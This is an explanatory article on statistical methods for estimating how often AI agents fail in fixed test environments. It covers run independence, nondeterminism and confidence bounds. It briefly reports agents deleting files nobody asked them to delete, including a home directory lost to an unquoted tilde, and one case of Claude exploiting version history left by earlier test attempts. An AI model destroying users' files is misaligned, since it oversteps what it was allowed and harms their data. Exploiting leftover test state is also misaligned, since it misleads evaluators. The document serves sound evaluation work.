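# Estimating how often an AI agent fails when its environment is fixed and its behaviour is random

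## The failure rate of an agent in a fixed environment

The failure rate of an AI agent is the probability that it will fail a particular task in a specified way. Testers estimate it by giving the agent the same task many times, resetting the environment to the same state before each attempt, and recording how often the failure happens. Attempts that start from the same state can end differently because the agent's language model generates text partly at random. An agent that has succeeded a thousand times may therefore fail on the next attempt. The failure rate is hard to estimate when the failure is so rare that testers may never see it.

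### Agents, tasks and runs

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that can also act, through a program called the harness. The harness gives the model descriptions of tools (such as a file editor, a web browser, or a shell for running operating system commands), carries out the tool calls the model writes, and returns the results so that the model can write the next call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which this loop repeats hundreds of times. Tests always evaluate the model and the harness together, so the same model in a different harness is a different agent with its own failure rate.

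A *task* is one instruction, one starting state of the environment and one rule for judging the outcome. A *suite* is the fixed set of tasks in a benchmark. A *run* is one attempt by the agent at one task, and it ends in a verdict from a *grader*, which may be a program, another model or a person. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and warns against confusing the outcome with the agent's account of it. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

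Between runs the tester *resets* the environment, usually by throwing away the used copy and starting a fresh one. Resetting takes some care because ordinary software depends on things like the time of day. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of construction-finance work, gives every run a new instance of its mock applications, a clock that the tester sets, and random numbers generated from a fixed seed. A *random seed* is the number a program starts from to generate a sequence of random-looking numbers, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A *fixed environment* is one that returns to the same state with the same seed before every run.

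Fixing the environment's seed does not fix the agent's behaviour. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), which tests agents in the video game Minecraft, sets the two seeds separately. The world seed is always 31, so the agent starts in the same place with the same resources nearby, while the agent's own seed runs from 5100 to 5104. Any spread in the results then comes from the agent. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026), a benchmark for studies of electricity grids, makes the same distinction. Its simulator should return the same verdict given the same actions, but the model may choose different actions next time. A result therefore counts as reproducible if its statistics are stable over repeated runs, even if the transcripts differ.

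### Why the model draws at random

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, which would seem to remove the randomness.

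At low temperature, a model can also get stuck repeating the same text. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave competition mathematics problems to open models that reason at length before answering, and all of them sometimes looped in this way at low temperature. One small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, did so in 30% of its responses at temperature zero. Higher temperatures largely removed the loops, but the small models still wrote longer answers than they needed to. Providers usually suggest temperatures between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

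Testers cannot choose the temperature for some models. The AWS page *Claude Fable 5* requires the temperature to be 1.0 or left unset, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the setting. Even where testers can set the temperature to zero, they would be measuring an agent that few people use.

### One task, one probability

When an agent attempts a task in a fixed environment, each token the model produces has a probability that depends on what came before it, and the starting state and the seed determine how the environment responds to each action. The product of the token probabilities is the probability of a complete run. The *failure rate*, p, is the sum of these products over every possible run that ends in the failure.

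Suppose an agent has to clear out a folder without deleting the protected files. In 1 run out of 100, it uses a single command to delete everything at once, and in 1 in 50 of those runs it fails to exclude the protected files. This contributes 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to p. In the other 99 runs out of 100, it deletes files one by one, and it deletes a protected file in 1 in 10,000 of those runs. This contributes 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.0001, so p is about 3 in 10,000.

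Nobody can compute this sum for a real agent, because there are too many possible runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity for a language model with a fixed input, and gives the example of GPT-2, a small model by present standards. With its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, GPT-2 can produce about 10^47 different sequences of just ten tokens. The failure probability p is still one fixed number, even if nobody can calculate it. Each run fails with probability p, so its outcome follows a Bernoulli distribution, like the toss of a bent coin. This is true however intricate the run is and however many different mistakes could lead to failure. Over n independent runs, the expected number of failures is np, and the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n.

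*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) builds its analysis on this model, but uses the probability of success rather than failure. If failure means not solving the task, p is one minus that probability. But failure often means something narrower, such as destroying a file, which an agent can do while still completing the task.

The coin model holds only under four assumptions, and test set-ups break each of them in practice.

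*The agent stays the same.* If a company updates a hosted model halfway through a test, the later runs test a different agent. The harness matters as much as the model. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) ran several models inside different open-source harnesses and checked whether they deleted files that nobody had asked them to delete. On file-management tasks, GPT-5 did so in 24% of cases with smolagents and 16.5% with OpenHands, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 8% with smolagents and 17% with OpenHands.

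*The starting state stays the same.* Restoring identical files does not always restore the same state. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports an experiment that used a fixed script in place of a model. The researchers saved 24 situations partway through a run and restored exact copies of them with the right seed. At one rate of simulated tool failures, 9 of the 24 continued differently from the original run, and at another rate, 20 did. The original run had already used some of its random numbers, while the restored copy started the sequence again from the beginning. When the researchers also saved the position in the sequence, all the differences disappeared. This problem will affect runs that restart partway through, but should not affect runs that all start from the beginning.

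*The runs are independent.* No run may affect another, and no temporary disturbance may affect several at once. Runs can share a fixed environment and still be independent, because it is the same for every run, but anything one run leaves behind can affect later ones. On some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Anthropic also warns in its guide that separate runs can fail together because the machine is short of memory. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, also treats its repeated-run statistics as probabilities about fresh attempts only if the attempts are independent and identically distributed, given the task and a fixed configuration.

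*The verdicts are correct.* If a grader wrongly reports a failure in 1 clean run out of 1,000, its false reports will far outnumber the real failures when the true rate is one in a million. Testers must also decide what counts as a failure. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training agents, separates infrastructure faults from agent failures and permits a retry only after an infrastructure fault. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, counts system errors as unsuccessful runs. Both choices are defensible, but the resulting rates are not comparable, because the first measures the agent and the second measures the whole service that a customer would use.

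### Three quantities that look alike

A benchmark result is usually a single percentage, which readers interpret in at least three different ways. They may take it as the failure rate p on one task, the mean failure rate over a fixed suite of tasks, or the mean over all the tasks the suite represents, such as every banking request that customers will ever make.

An agent's mean failure rate on a test suite can differ substantially from its mean over the wider population of tasks, as in this example adapted from Milletarì and Kundu, with failures in place of successes. An agent fails at one kind of task with probability 0.8 and at another with probability 0.2. A suite with one task of each kind has a mean failure rate of 0.5. If the harder kind is three times as common as the easier kind in the population, the population mean is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. A million more runs of the two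 tasks in the suite would give a very precise estimate of the suite mean but would not improve the estimate of the population mean.

The usual measure for a suite is *pass@1*, the probability that one run succeeds, averaged over the suite's tasks. If every unsuccessful run counts as a failure, the suite's mean failure rate is 1 − pass@1. *One Success Isn't Reliability* covers 507 tasks with 20 runs each, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers 500 tasks with 10 runs each, pooling all the runs to estimate pass@1. Many benchmarks run each task once and report the share solved, which is a noisier estimate of pass@1 and gives almost no information about any particular task.

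An average failure rate can hide large differences between tasks. *Bank-World* ran each of 25 tasks eight times. In one of its two settings, the model listed as Sol fully passed 8 tasks on every attempt, 5 on none, and 12 on only some. Averaging is even more misleading when failures are rare and serious. Suppose one task in a suite of 500 leads the agent to delete protected files once in 100 runs, and the other 499 never do. The mean rate across the suite is 1 in 50,000, which looks reassuring but isn't the rate for any of the tasks.

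NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the suite mean "benchmark accuracy" and the population mean "generalized accuracy". The uncertainty is wider for the population mean because it has to account for tasks that the suite leaves out. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Which quantity a tester should use depends on the decision they are making. Someone about to use an agent for one repetitive job needs p for that job, which a leaderboard does not provide.

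### What counts as rare

Failure rates that count as rare range from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion. A few hundred runs will usually produce one or two failures at a rate of 1 in 100, but a tester would need a billion runs, on average, to see one failure at a rate of 1 in a billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion as an example of the range in which running the unaltered model and counting failures is computationally infeasible.

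Even small failure rates matter when an agent runs often. At a million runs a day, a failure rate of one in a million produces an average of one failure a day, with about a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. At the same volume, a rate of 1 in 100 produces ten thousand failures a day, and a rate of one in a billion produces one roughly every three years. Yang and colleagues consider more than a billion people running agents at the same time, where even a rate of one in a billion can produce many failures.

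The more harm a failure can do, the rarer a user should require it to be, and deleting files can do serious harm. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the 207 that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 39% were deletions. In one, an agent tried to remove a file named "~" and removed the user's home directory instead, because the shell expands an unquoted tilde to that directory's path. Among the reports that showed whether the harm was recoverable, 23% ended in total loss of the data. These reports show that the failure happens and can be severe, but they can't be used to estimate its rate, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

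### Two hundred clean runs

Suppose a file-management agent is told to tidy a cluttered project folder in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a file system where it can do no lasting harm. Some of the files are protected, and the agent must not delete them. Before each run, the tester restores the same files, clock and seed. Afterwards, a script compares the protected files with a list made at the start, much as Do and colleagues compare the files before and after a run. If any protected file is missing, the run is a failure. The tester does this 200 times, and no protected file goes missing in any run.

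The observed failure rate in those 200 runs is zero. The standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, is also zero if the tester calculates it by putting the observed rate into the formula. Milletarì and Kundu warn against reading this as proof that the true rate is zero. An agent that never deletes a protected file would produce 200 clean runs, but an agent that deletes one in every million runs would almost certainly produce them too. An agent that deletes one in every ten runs almost certainly would not. The *upper bound* is the largest failure rate still compatible with the runs at a stated confidence, usually 95%, and here it lies between one in a million and one in ten.

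Researchers disagree about how best to estimate this failure rate. Some count failures over as many runs as they need to bound the rate. Others argue that one run per task is enough to rank agents, or want benchmarks to report consistency as well as the average. When failures are too rare to appear in these runs, the competing proposals are to sample from an altered model that fails more often and reweight the results, to branch from partly finished runs that have come closer to failure, or to extrapolate from rates large enough to measure.

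## Why identical runs end differently

Runs can end differently even when the tester restores the files, the clock and the environment's seed before each one, because the model still samples its tokens at random. Even with random sampling turned off, small differences in the servers' arithmetic can make two runs diverge, and the reset often misses parts of the environment. It matters for estimating the failure rate whether each of these sources varies independently from run to run or affects many runs at once.

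### One different token

To draw a token, the software lays the candidates' probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range, and takes the token whose stretch of the line contains the number. If the model gives "list" a probability of 0.7 and "delete" a probability of 0.3, a random number of 0.45 produces "list" and 0.82 produces "delete". Two runs that differ in a single token can have different probabilities for every token that follows. An agent's runs also diverge through the environment, because a different command returns a different output.

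Many of these differences don't affect the outcome, since an agent can look for a file in a dozen ways and find it each time. Others lead the agent to a different plan, and a rare failure may occur under only one of the plans.

### Arithmetic at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, the same input often produces different text. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

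A language model performs many additions for each token, and changing their order shifts the token probabilities slightly. The shift matters only when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two answers to the same question. In one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that token on.

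Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to graphics processors (GPUs), where many threads add numbers in parallel on a varying schedule. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quotes this explanation and corrects it. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave exactly the same result every time. The article traces the problem to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes to keep the hardware busy. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, so traffic can change a user's output.

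Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size directly, along with the type and number of GPUs, so their experiment does not depend on which explanation is right. They ran four small open models under all 12 combinations at temperature zero. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME'24 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations. That is about three questions, since the competition has only 30. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit numbers, it fell to zero on AIME'24 and 0.12 points on the 500 problems.

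Thinking Machines Lab sent a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers substituted routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a separate test with a smaller model, these routines increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

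Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7, repeating each configuration 30 times. The scores spread about as widely at temperature zero as at 0.7, and in several cases more widely. They conclude that token sampling does not explain the instability, which is a stronger claim than the result supports. Random draws would make the runs differ at 0.7 even on a perfectly repeatable server, and rounding can make them differ at zero. Once two texts differ, the spread in their scores depends mainly on how much the later steps matter, so it can be similar whatever caused the first difference.

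### Sixty thousand runs of the same 500 tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measured the combined effect on agents using SWE-bench Verified, a suite in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project and automated tests check the fix. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus tested three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for this kind of work) and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. Each model ran in two harnesses, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, zero and the one its developers suggest. Each of the 12 resulting configurations ran ten times on each of the 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs and 1.88 million tool calls.

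Each configuration ran ten times on every task, so it has ten single-run scores. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of those scores, as percentages of tasks solved.

| Model and harness | Suggested temperature | Score at suggested temperature | Score at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
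| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of a configuration's ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For instance, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at its suggested temperature scored between 21.4% and 26.4%. A developer who ran the suite once before a change and once after it could see the score rise by several points even if the change had no effect. The paper also gives the number of runs needed to compare two agents, and reports pass@k and pass^k.

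Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread of scores in any of the six pairs. The spread was larger in four and the same in two. The increases may be due to chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten scores can easily be a quarter too high or too low. But the results don't support the idea that temperature zero makes an agent repeatable. It also changed the success rate being estimated for DeepSWE-preview, which fell by 11 percentage points in one harness and 15 in the other, while Devstral-2 scored about the same.

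The paper also compares pairs of transcripts and finds that they typically first differ within the first 1% of the transcript. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference was at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, it was at token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature zero. Setting the temperature to zero therefore delayed the first difference by a few dozen tokens, in transcripts thousands of tokens long. The paper predicts that runs will diverge more on longer tasks, but does not test this.

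One pair of runs shows how a small difference can grow. The task, from the web framework Django, was to let programmers loop directly over a Paginator, the object that splits a long list into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning. They diverged at token 94, where one began to propose searching for the Paginator class and the other began to propose checking the Django source code. The first run then searched a single file, whose path it had correctly assumed, but it inserted the new code in the wrong place, broke the program's syntax and failed. The second run searched the whole directory, examined the code more widely and solved the task.

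Two runs can't establish that the wording at token 94 decided the outcome. If each were continued again from the same point, the first might succeed and the second might fail. Showing that the wording mattered would require running many continuations from each version and counting how many succeeded.

### What the reset leaves out

Some tasks include randomness by design. For example, another language model may play a customer the agent has to deal with, and that model also draws its tokens at random. The tester can write the customer's lines in advance, but a script can't cover every question an agent might ask. Other sources of randomness are accidental. If nobody resets the clock, the right answer to a request for last month's invoices is different in January than in June.

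The coin model from the previous section still applies with this kind of randomness. If each run generates the simulated customer's behaviour afresh, every run has the same probability of failing, averaged over everything the customer might do. The tester should describe the result as a failure rate for a slightly variable environment.

Connections to the outside world are harder to handle because the resources they reach can change permanently. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, started every run from a frozen copy of the task's software. Agents could still reach the internet, however, and by May 2026 the maintainers had found nine tasks that had changed because of changes in outside resources. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at 12. Connections can also fail temporarily. *Dissecting model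 behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that some SWE-bench Verified tasks fail intermittently, even if the agent's fix is correct, when a web address used in the tests does not respond.

Time limits affect far more runs. On the revised version of the same command-line benchmark, Buchanan and colleagues found that over half of all failed runs had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% in the Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Claude Code. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in the Codex harness than in Terminus-2, but most of the gap disappeared when both had up to 32 times as long. A time limit also makes the result depend on server traffic, because an agent that would finish at a quiet hour can time out at a busy one even if it makes exactly the same choices.

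Memory and processor limits have similar effects. In Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026), scores on the same benchmark differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous set-ups. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* found that removing the time and memory limits raised pass@1 by 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a handful of tasks that had repeatedly timed out under the limits.

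These figures compare one setting with another, so they show how far a limit moves the average but do not directly show how much identical runs differ under one setting. Identical runs can end differently when they come close to the limit. For example, a program that needs nearly all the available memory may finish on one attempt and crash on the next. Terminal-Bench found eight tasks in which at least one valid approach could not consistently finish with the resources allowed. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench addresses this by giving every task eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never use up. One weaker model, Sonnet 5, still occasionally ran out of time, and its running times varied widely.

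The environment's share of the variation can also be very small. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They ran six pairings of an agent and a model 52 times each, using a new container (a sealed-off copy of the software environment) for every run. The score was the chance that the finished program would rank a late flight above a punctual one. Its standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was typically 0.0107. When the researchers reran an agent's finished code from scratch, the score changed by at most about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from agents writing different code in different runs.

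### Copies add no evidence

Suppose the tester of the file-management agent also removes the remaining randomness, by using the same seed for the model's draws in every run and a server that always adds numbers in the same order. Since the environment is fixed too, every run is now identical, token for token, and the 200 clean runs provide no more evidence than one. An agent that deletes a protected file in one run out of ten would have a 90% chance of passing this test. With 200 independent runs, its chance would be 0.9^200, less than one in a billion.

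The tester should therefore keep the environment's seed fixed and change the seed for the model's draws on each run, as in the Minecraft benchmark described earlier. Repeatable inference is still useful if the tester records each run's seed, because anyone can then replay a failure exactly and examine it.

A fixed seed on an ordinary server is more deceptive. Yuan and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee identical output. Each run uses the same random numbers, but rounding differences sometimes move the boundary between two tokens past one of those numbers, and the runs diverge. The transcripts then differ enough to look like independent attempts. But if a failure requires an unusual random number at an early step, the shared seed supplies that number in nearly every run or in almost none. Temperature zero causes much the same problem. In the Feynman test, how often "New York City"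 appeared depended on how the server batched the requests, so another day's traffic might have given a different count.

Potatmitis and colleagues note that most providers' interfaces either lack a seed setting or do not keep outputs the same when the infrastructure changes. This matters little for estimating a failure rate, since each repeated call at a normal temperature should sample its output anew anyway.

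### Checking that runs are independent

Runs that are not exact copies can still share a cause of failure, and then they carry less information than the same number of independent runs. If runs come in groups of m, and the outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, then n runs estimate the failure rate about as precisely as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 200 runs are equivalent to 200/1.9, or about 105, independent runs. If all ten runs in a group always succeed or fail together, the 200 runs are equivalent to 20.

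Runs can become linked through stored responses, because some software saves the answer to each request and returns it whenever the same request comes in again. Every run of a task starts with the same request, so every run receives the same first answer, and if the environment also responds identically, the whole run repeats. Prompt caching, which many providers offer, does not cause this, because it only saves the work of processing the input and the model still draws a new output. The tester can detect stored responses by comparing transcripts. DeepSWE-preview's runs usually diverged by about the fifth token at its suggested temperature, so two runs of such an agent that agree for a thousand tokens almost certainly share a stored response or a seed.

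State from one run can also survive the reset before the next. *Scientific Agents (2026)* tested agents on scientific problems in cloud containers that the provider sometimes reused. Between runs the system cleared only the working directory, so installed packages and temporary files could remain for the next job. *Scientific Agents* did not record which container each job used, so jobs that had shared one could not be identified. A tester can check for leftover state by leaving a marked file in several places at the end of one run and looking for it at the start of the next. Recording the container, machine and time of every run lets the tester compare failure rates across them afterwards.

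Some leftovers don't link the runs together. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* found that the public containers for SWE-Bench-Pro, another coding benchmark, still held each project's later history, including the correct fix. After the researchers removed that history, Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.45% to 50.58%. Every run had started with the same history, so the runs could be independent and their scores could still overstate how often the model solves the tasks without access to the fix.

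A change to a hosted model during a test is harder to catch. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the model names and agent versions, but the companies hosting the models could still change the underlying build or send requests to different machines without telling anyone. In one comparison, they ran the smaller model a day before the larger one, so an overnight change would have looked like a difference between the models. Alternating runs of the two models would have protected the comparison from this problem.

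When a test covers a single agent, the order of the failures can reveal that something changed during the test. Suppose 10 of 200 runs fail, and 9 of those failures fall in the same half of the test. If the runs were independent and the failure rate constant, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. The tester should then look for an update, a slow period or a faulty machine before combining the results from the two halves.

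The spread of scores across runs of a whole suite is another check. If tasks succeed or fail independently within a run, the variance of the number solved is the sum of p(1 − p) over the tasks, where p is each task's probability of success. For 500 tasks, the standard deviation of the score is then at most 2.2 percentage points, and it is lower if the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly never solves others. A larger spread means that something is making many tasks succeed or fail together. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reported standard deviations of up to 1.8 points, which is below this limit, although a stricter test would use the estimated probability for each task.

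The tester whose 200 runs were all clean can't use checks based on failures, but can apply the same checks to something common, such as the number of tool calls, the length of the transcript, or whether the agent deleted files one by one or all at once. If these drift during the test or cluster by machine, the runs are probably not independent, and the failure rate may have drifted too. Finding neither drift nor clustering is reassuring, but there could still be a disturbance that affects only the rare failure.

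## Counting failures over repeated runs

Plain sampling means running the unaltered agent many times and counting how often it fails. Its main strength is that it assumes very little. It doesn't require the model's weights or token probabilities, so it works even for a model that a company offers only through an interface. If the runs are independent and share one failure rate, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and the tester can calculate exact confidence limits on the rate. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) includes a proof that such limits hold for any number of runs and any true rate, without a large-sample approximation.

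The assumption most likely to fail is that the runs are independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) samples the same prompts repeatedly and treats each response as an independent trial, but calls this a practical approximation.

The main objection to plain sampling is that it takes many runs. The number needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate, and a complex run can cost several dollars.

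### The rule of three

The chance of n clean runs, (1 − p)^n, falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which it has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For the file-management agent with 200 clean runs, the rule gives 3/200, or 1.5%, and the exact formula gives 1.49%. The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 1 in 67 at 95% confidence. Even after 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the same confidence level.

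The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this agent's rate is below 1.5%. An agent with a higher rate would produce 200 clean runs less than 5% of the time. To calculate that probability, the tester would also need to assume how probable the different rates were before the test. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the same bound for a tool that detects AI-written text, adds that the bound does not predict that there will be no future errors. An agent that fails 1.5% of the time would average three failures in its next 200 runs.

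### When some runs fail

If k of the n runs fail, the upper bound is the failure rate p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is 5%. For one failure, p solves (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing control policies as black boxes, gives the general solution as the 95th percentile of the Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, which standard statistics libraries can compute.

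The table gives the upper bound for up to three failures, and the number of runs needed to bring that bound below three rates. The numbers of runs are rounded, except in the top row and the 1-in-100 column.

| Failures seen | Upper bound after n runs | After 200 runs | Runs for 1 in 100 | Runs for 1 in 1,000 | Runs for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
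| 1 | 4.7/n | 2.3% | 473 | 4,740 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 3.1% | 628 | 6,290 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 3.8% | 773 | 7,750 | 77,500 |

Making the upper bound on the failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many runs, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 1.5 times as many.

An agent's failure rate has to be well below the bound for the agent to have a good chance of passing. Suppose the tester requires 299 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 100. An agent that fails once in 200 runs, half as often as the bound, has only a 22% chance of passing. Even an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs has only a 74% chance. If the tester instead plans 773 runs and allows up to three failures, that agent's chance rises to 99%. An agent that fails once in 100 runs has about a 5% chance of passing either test. The longer test therefore passes many more good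 agents without passing more bad ones, as long as the tester chooses it before seeing any results.

### Finding, bounding and measuring a failure

A tester may want to see the failure happen once, to show that it is rarer than some limit, or to measure how often it happens. These goals require very different numbers of runs.

If an agent fails at rate p, seeing one failure takes 1/p runs on average, and about 3/p runs for a 95% chance. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, that means 1,000 runs on average and 2,995 for a 95% chance. One failure may be enough for a developer who wants a transcript to debug, but it gives only a rough idea of the rate. One failure in 1,000 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180.

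*Bounding the rate* means showing that it is below a chosen limit. If no run fails, the number of runs needed is about three divided by that limit. This number doesn't depend on the true rate, though the true rate has to be well below the limit for the test to succeed. Runs without failures leave the lower limit on the rate at zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) counts this as a major limitation of plain sampling, because getting the lower limit above zero can take an enormous number of samples.

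*Measuring the rate* with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100/p runs when p is small. The standard error of the estimated rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), so the relative error is close to 1/√(np). This is 10% when np is 100, so the tester needs to see about a hundred failures. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, that takes 100,000 runs, compared with 2,995 for the bound. A 95% interval of plus or minus 10% would take nearly four times as many runs.

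Extra runs make failures easier to find but should not change the average failure rate. Broadwater's study gave four models 90 safety prompts. With three responses per prompt at temperature zero, Gemma-3N-E4B scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 (1 is perfect). With 100 responses per prompt at the same temperature, they failed 19.5% and 7.8% of the time, respectively. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides such differences.

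That conclusion holds for individual prompts. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of producing no failures in three attempts, and less than a 1% chance of producing none in 100. But the average over three responses per prompt is an unbiased estimate of the average over 100. Under the study's scoring rule, the failures in the longer test correspond to scores of about 0.88 and 0.92. These differ from the reported scores by far more than chance would produce with 270 responses per model, so something other than the number of responses probably differed between the two tests.

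### Exact, Wilson and Bayesian intervals

Most published error bars for AI benchmarks use a simpler formula than the exact bound. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). If the observed failure rate over n runs is p̂, the 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

After zero failures, as in the 200 clean runs earlier, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. After one failure in 200 runs, the interval is −0.5% to 1.5%, although a failure rate can't be negative. The formula is unreliable here because it uses the observed rate to estimate how much that rate varies, and a handful of failures is too few for that.

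The *Clopper-Pearson interval* avoids the approximation by using the binomial distribution directly. It contains every rate that an exact test would not reject given the observed count. The upper end of the one-sided 95% interval is the bound derived above. The two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so after zero failures its upper end is 3.7/n instead of 3/n. After 200 clean runs, that is 1.8% instead of 1.5%. Software usually gives the two-sided interval by default, so a tester who needs only an upper bound should request the one-sided version.

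The *Wilson interval* also uses the bell curve, but calculates the spread from each possible rate p instead of from the observed rate p̂. It contains every p for which p̂ lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. The spread is zero only at p = 0 or 1. After zero failures, the upper end is 3.84/(n + 3.84), or 1.9% for 200 runs.

The *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how probable each failure rate was before the test. With a uniform prior, which makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally probable, the distribution after k failures in n runs is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). The interval's upper end is exactly the Clopper-Pearson upper end for k failures in n + 1 runs, so the two barely differ in practice.

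| Two-sided 95% interval | No failures in 200 runs | One failure in 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.5% to 1.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 1.8% | 0.01% to 2.8% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.9% | 0.09% to 2.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.01% to 1.8% | 0.12% to 2.7% |

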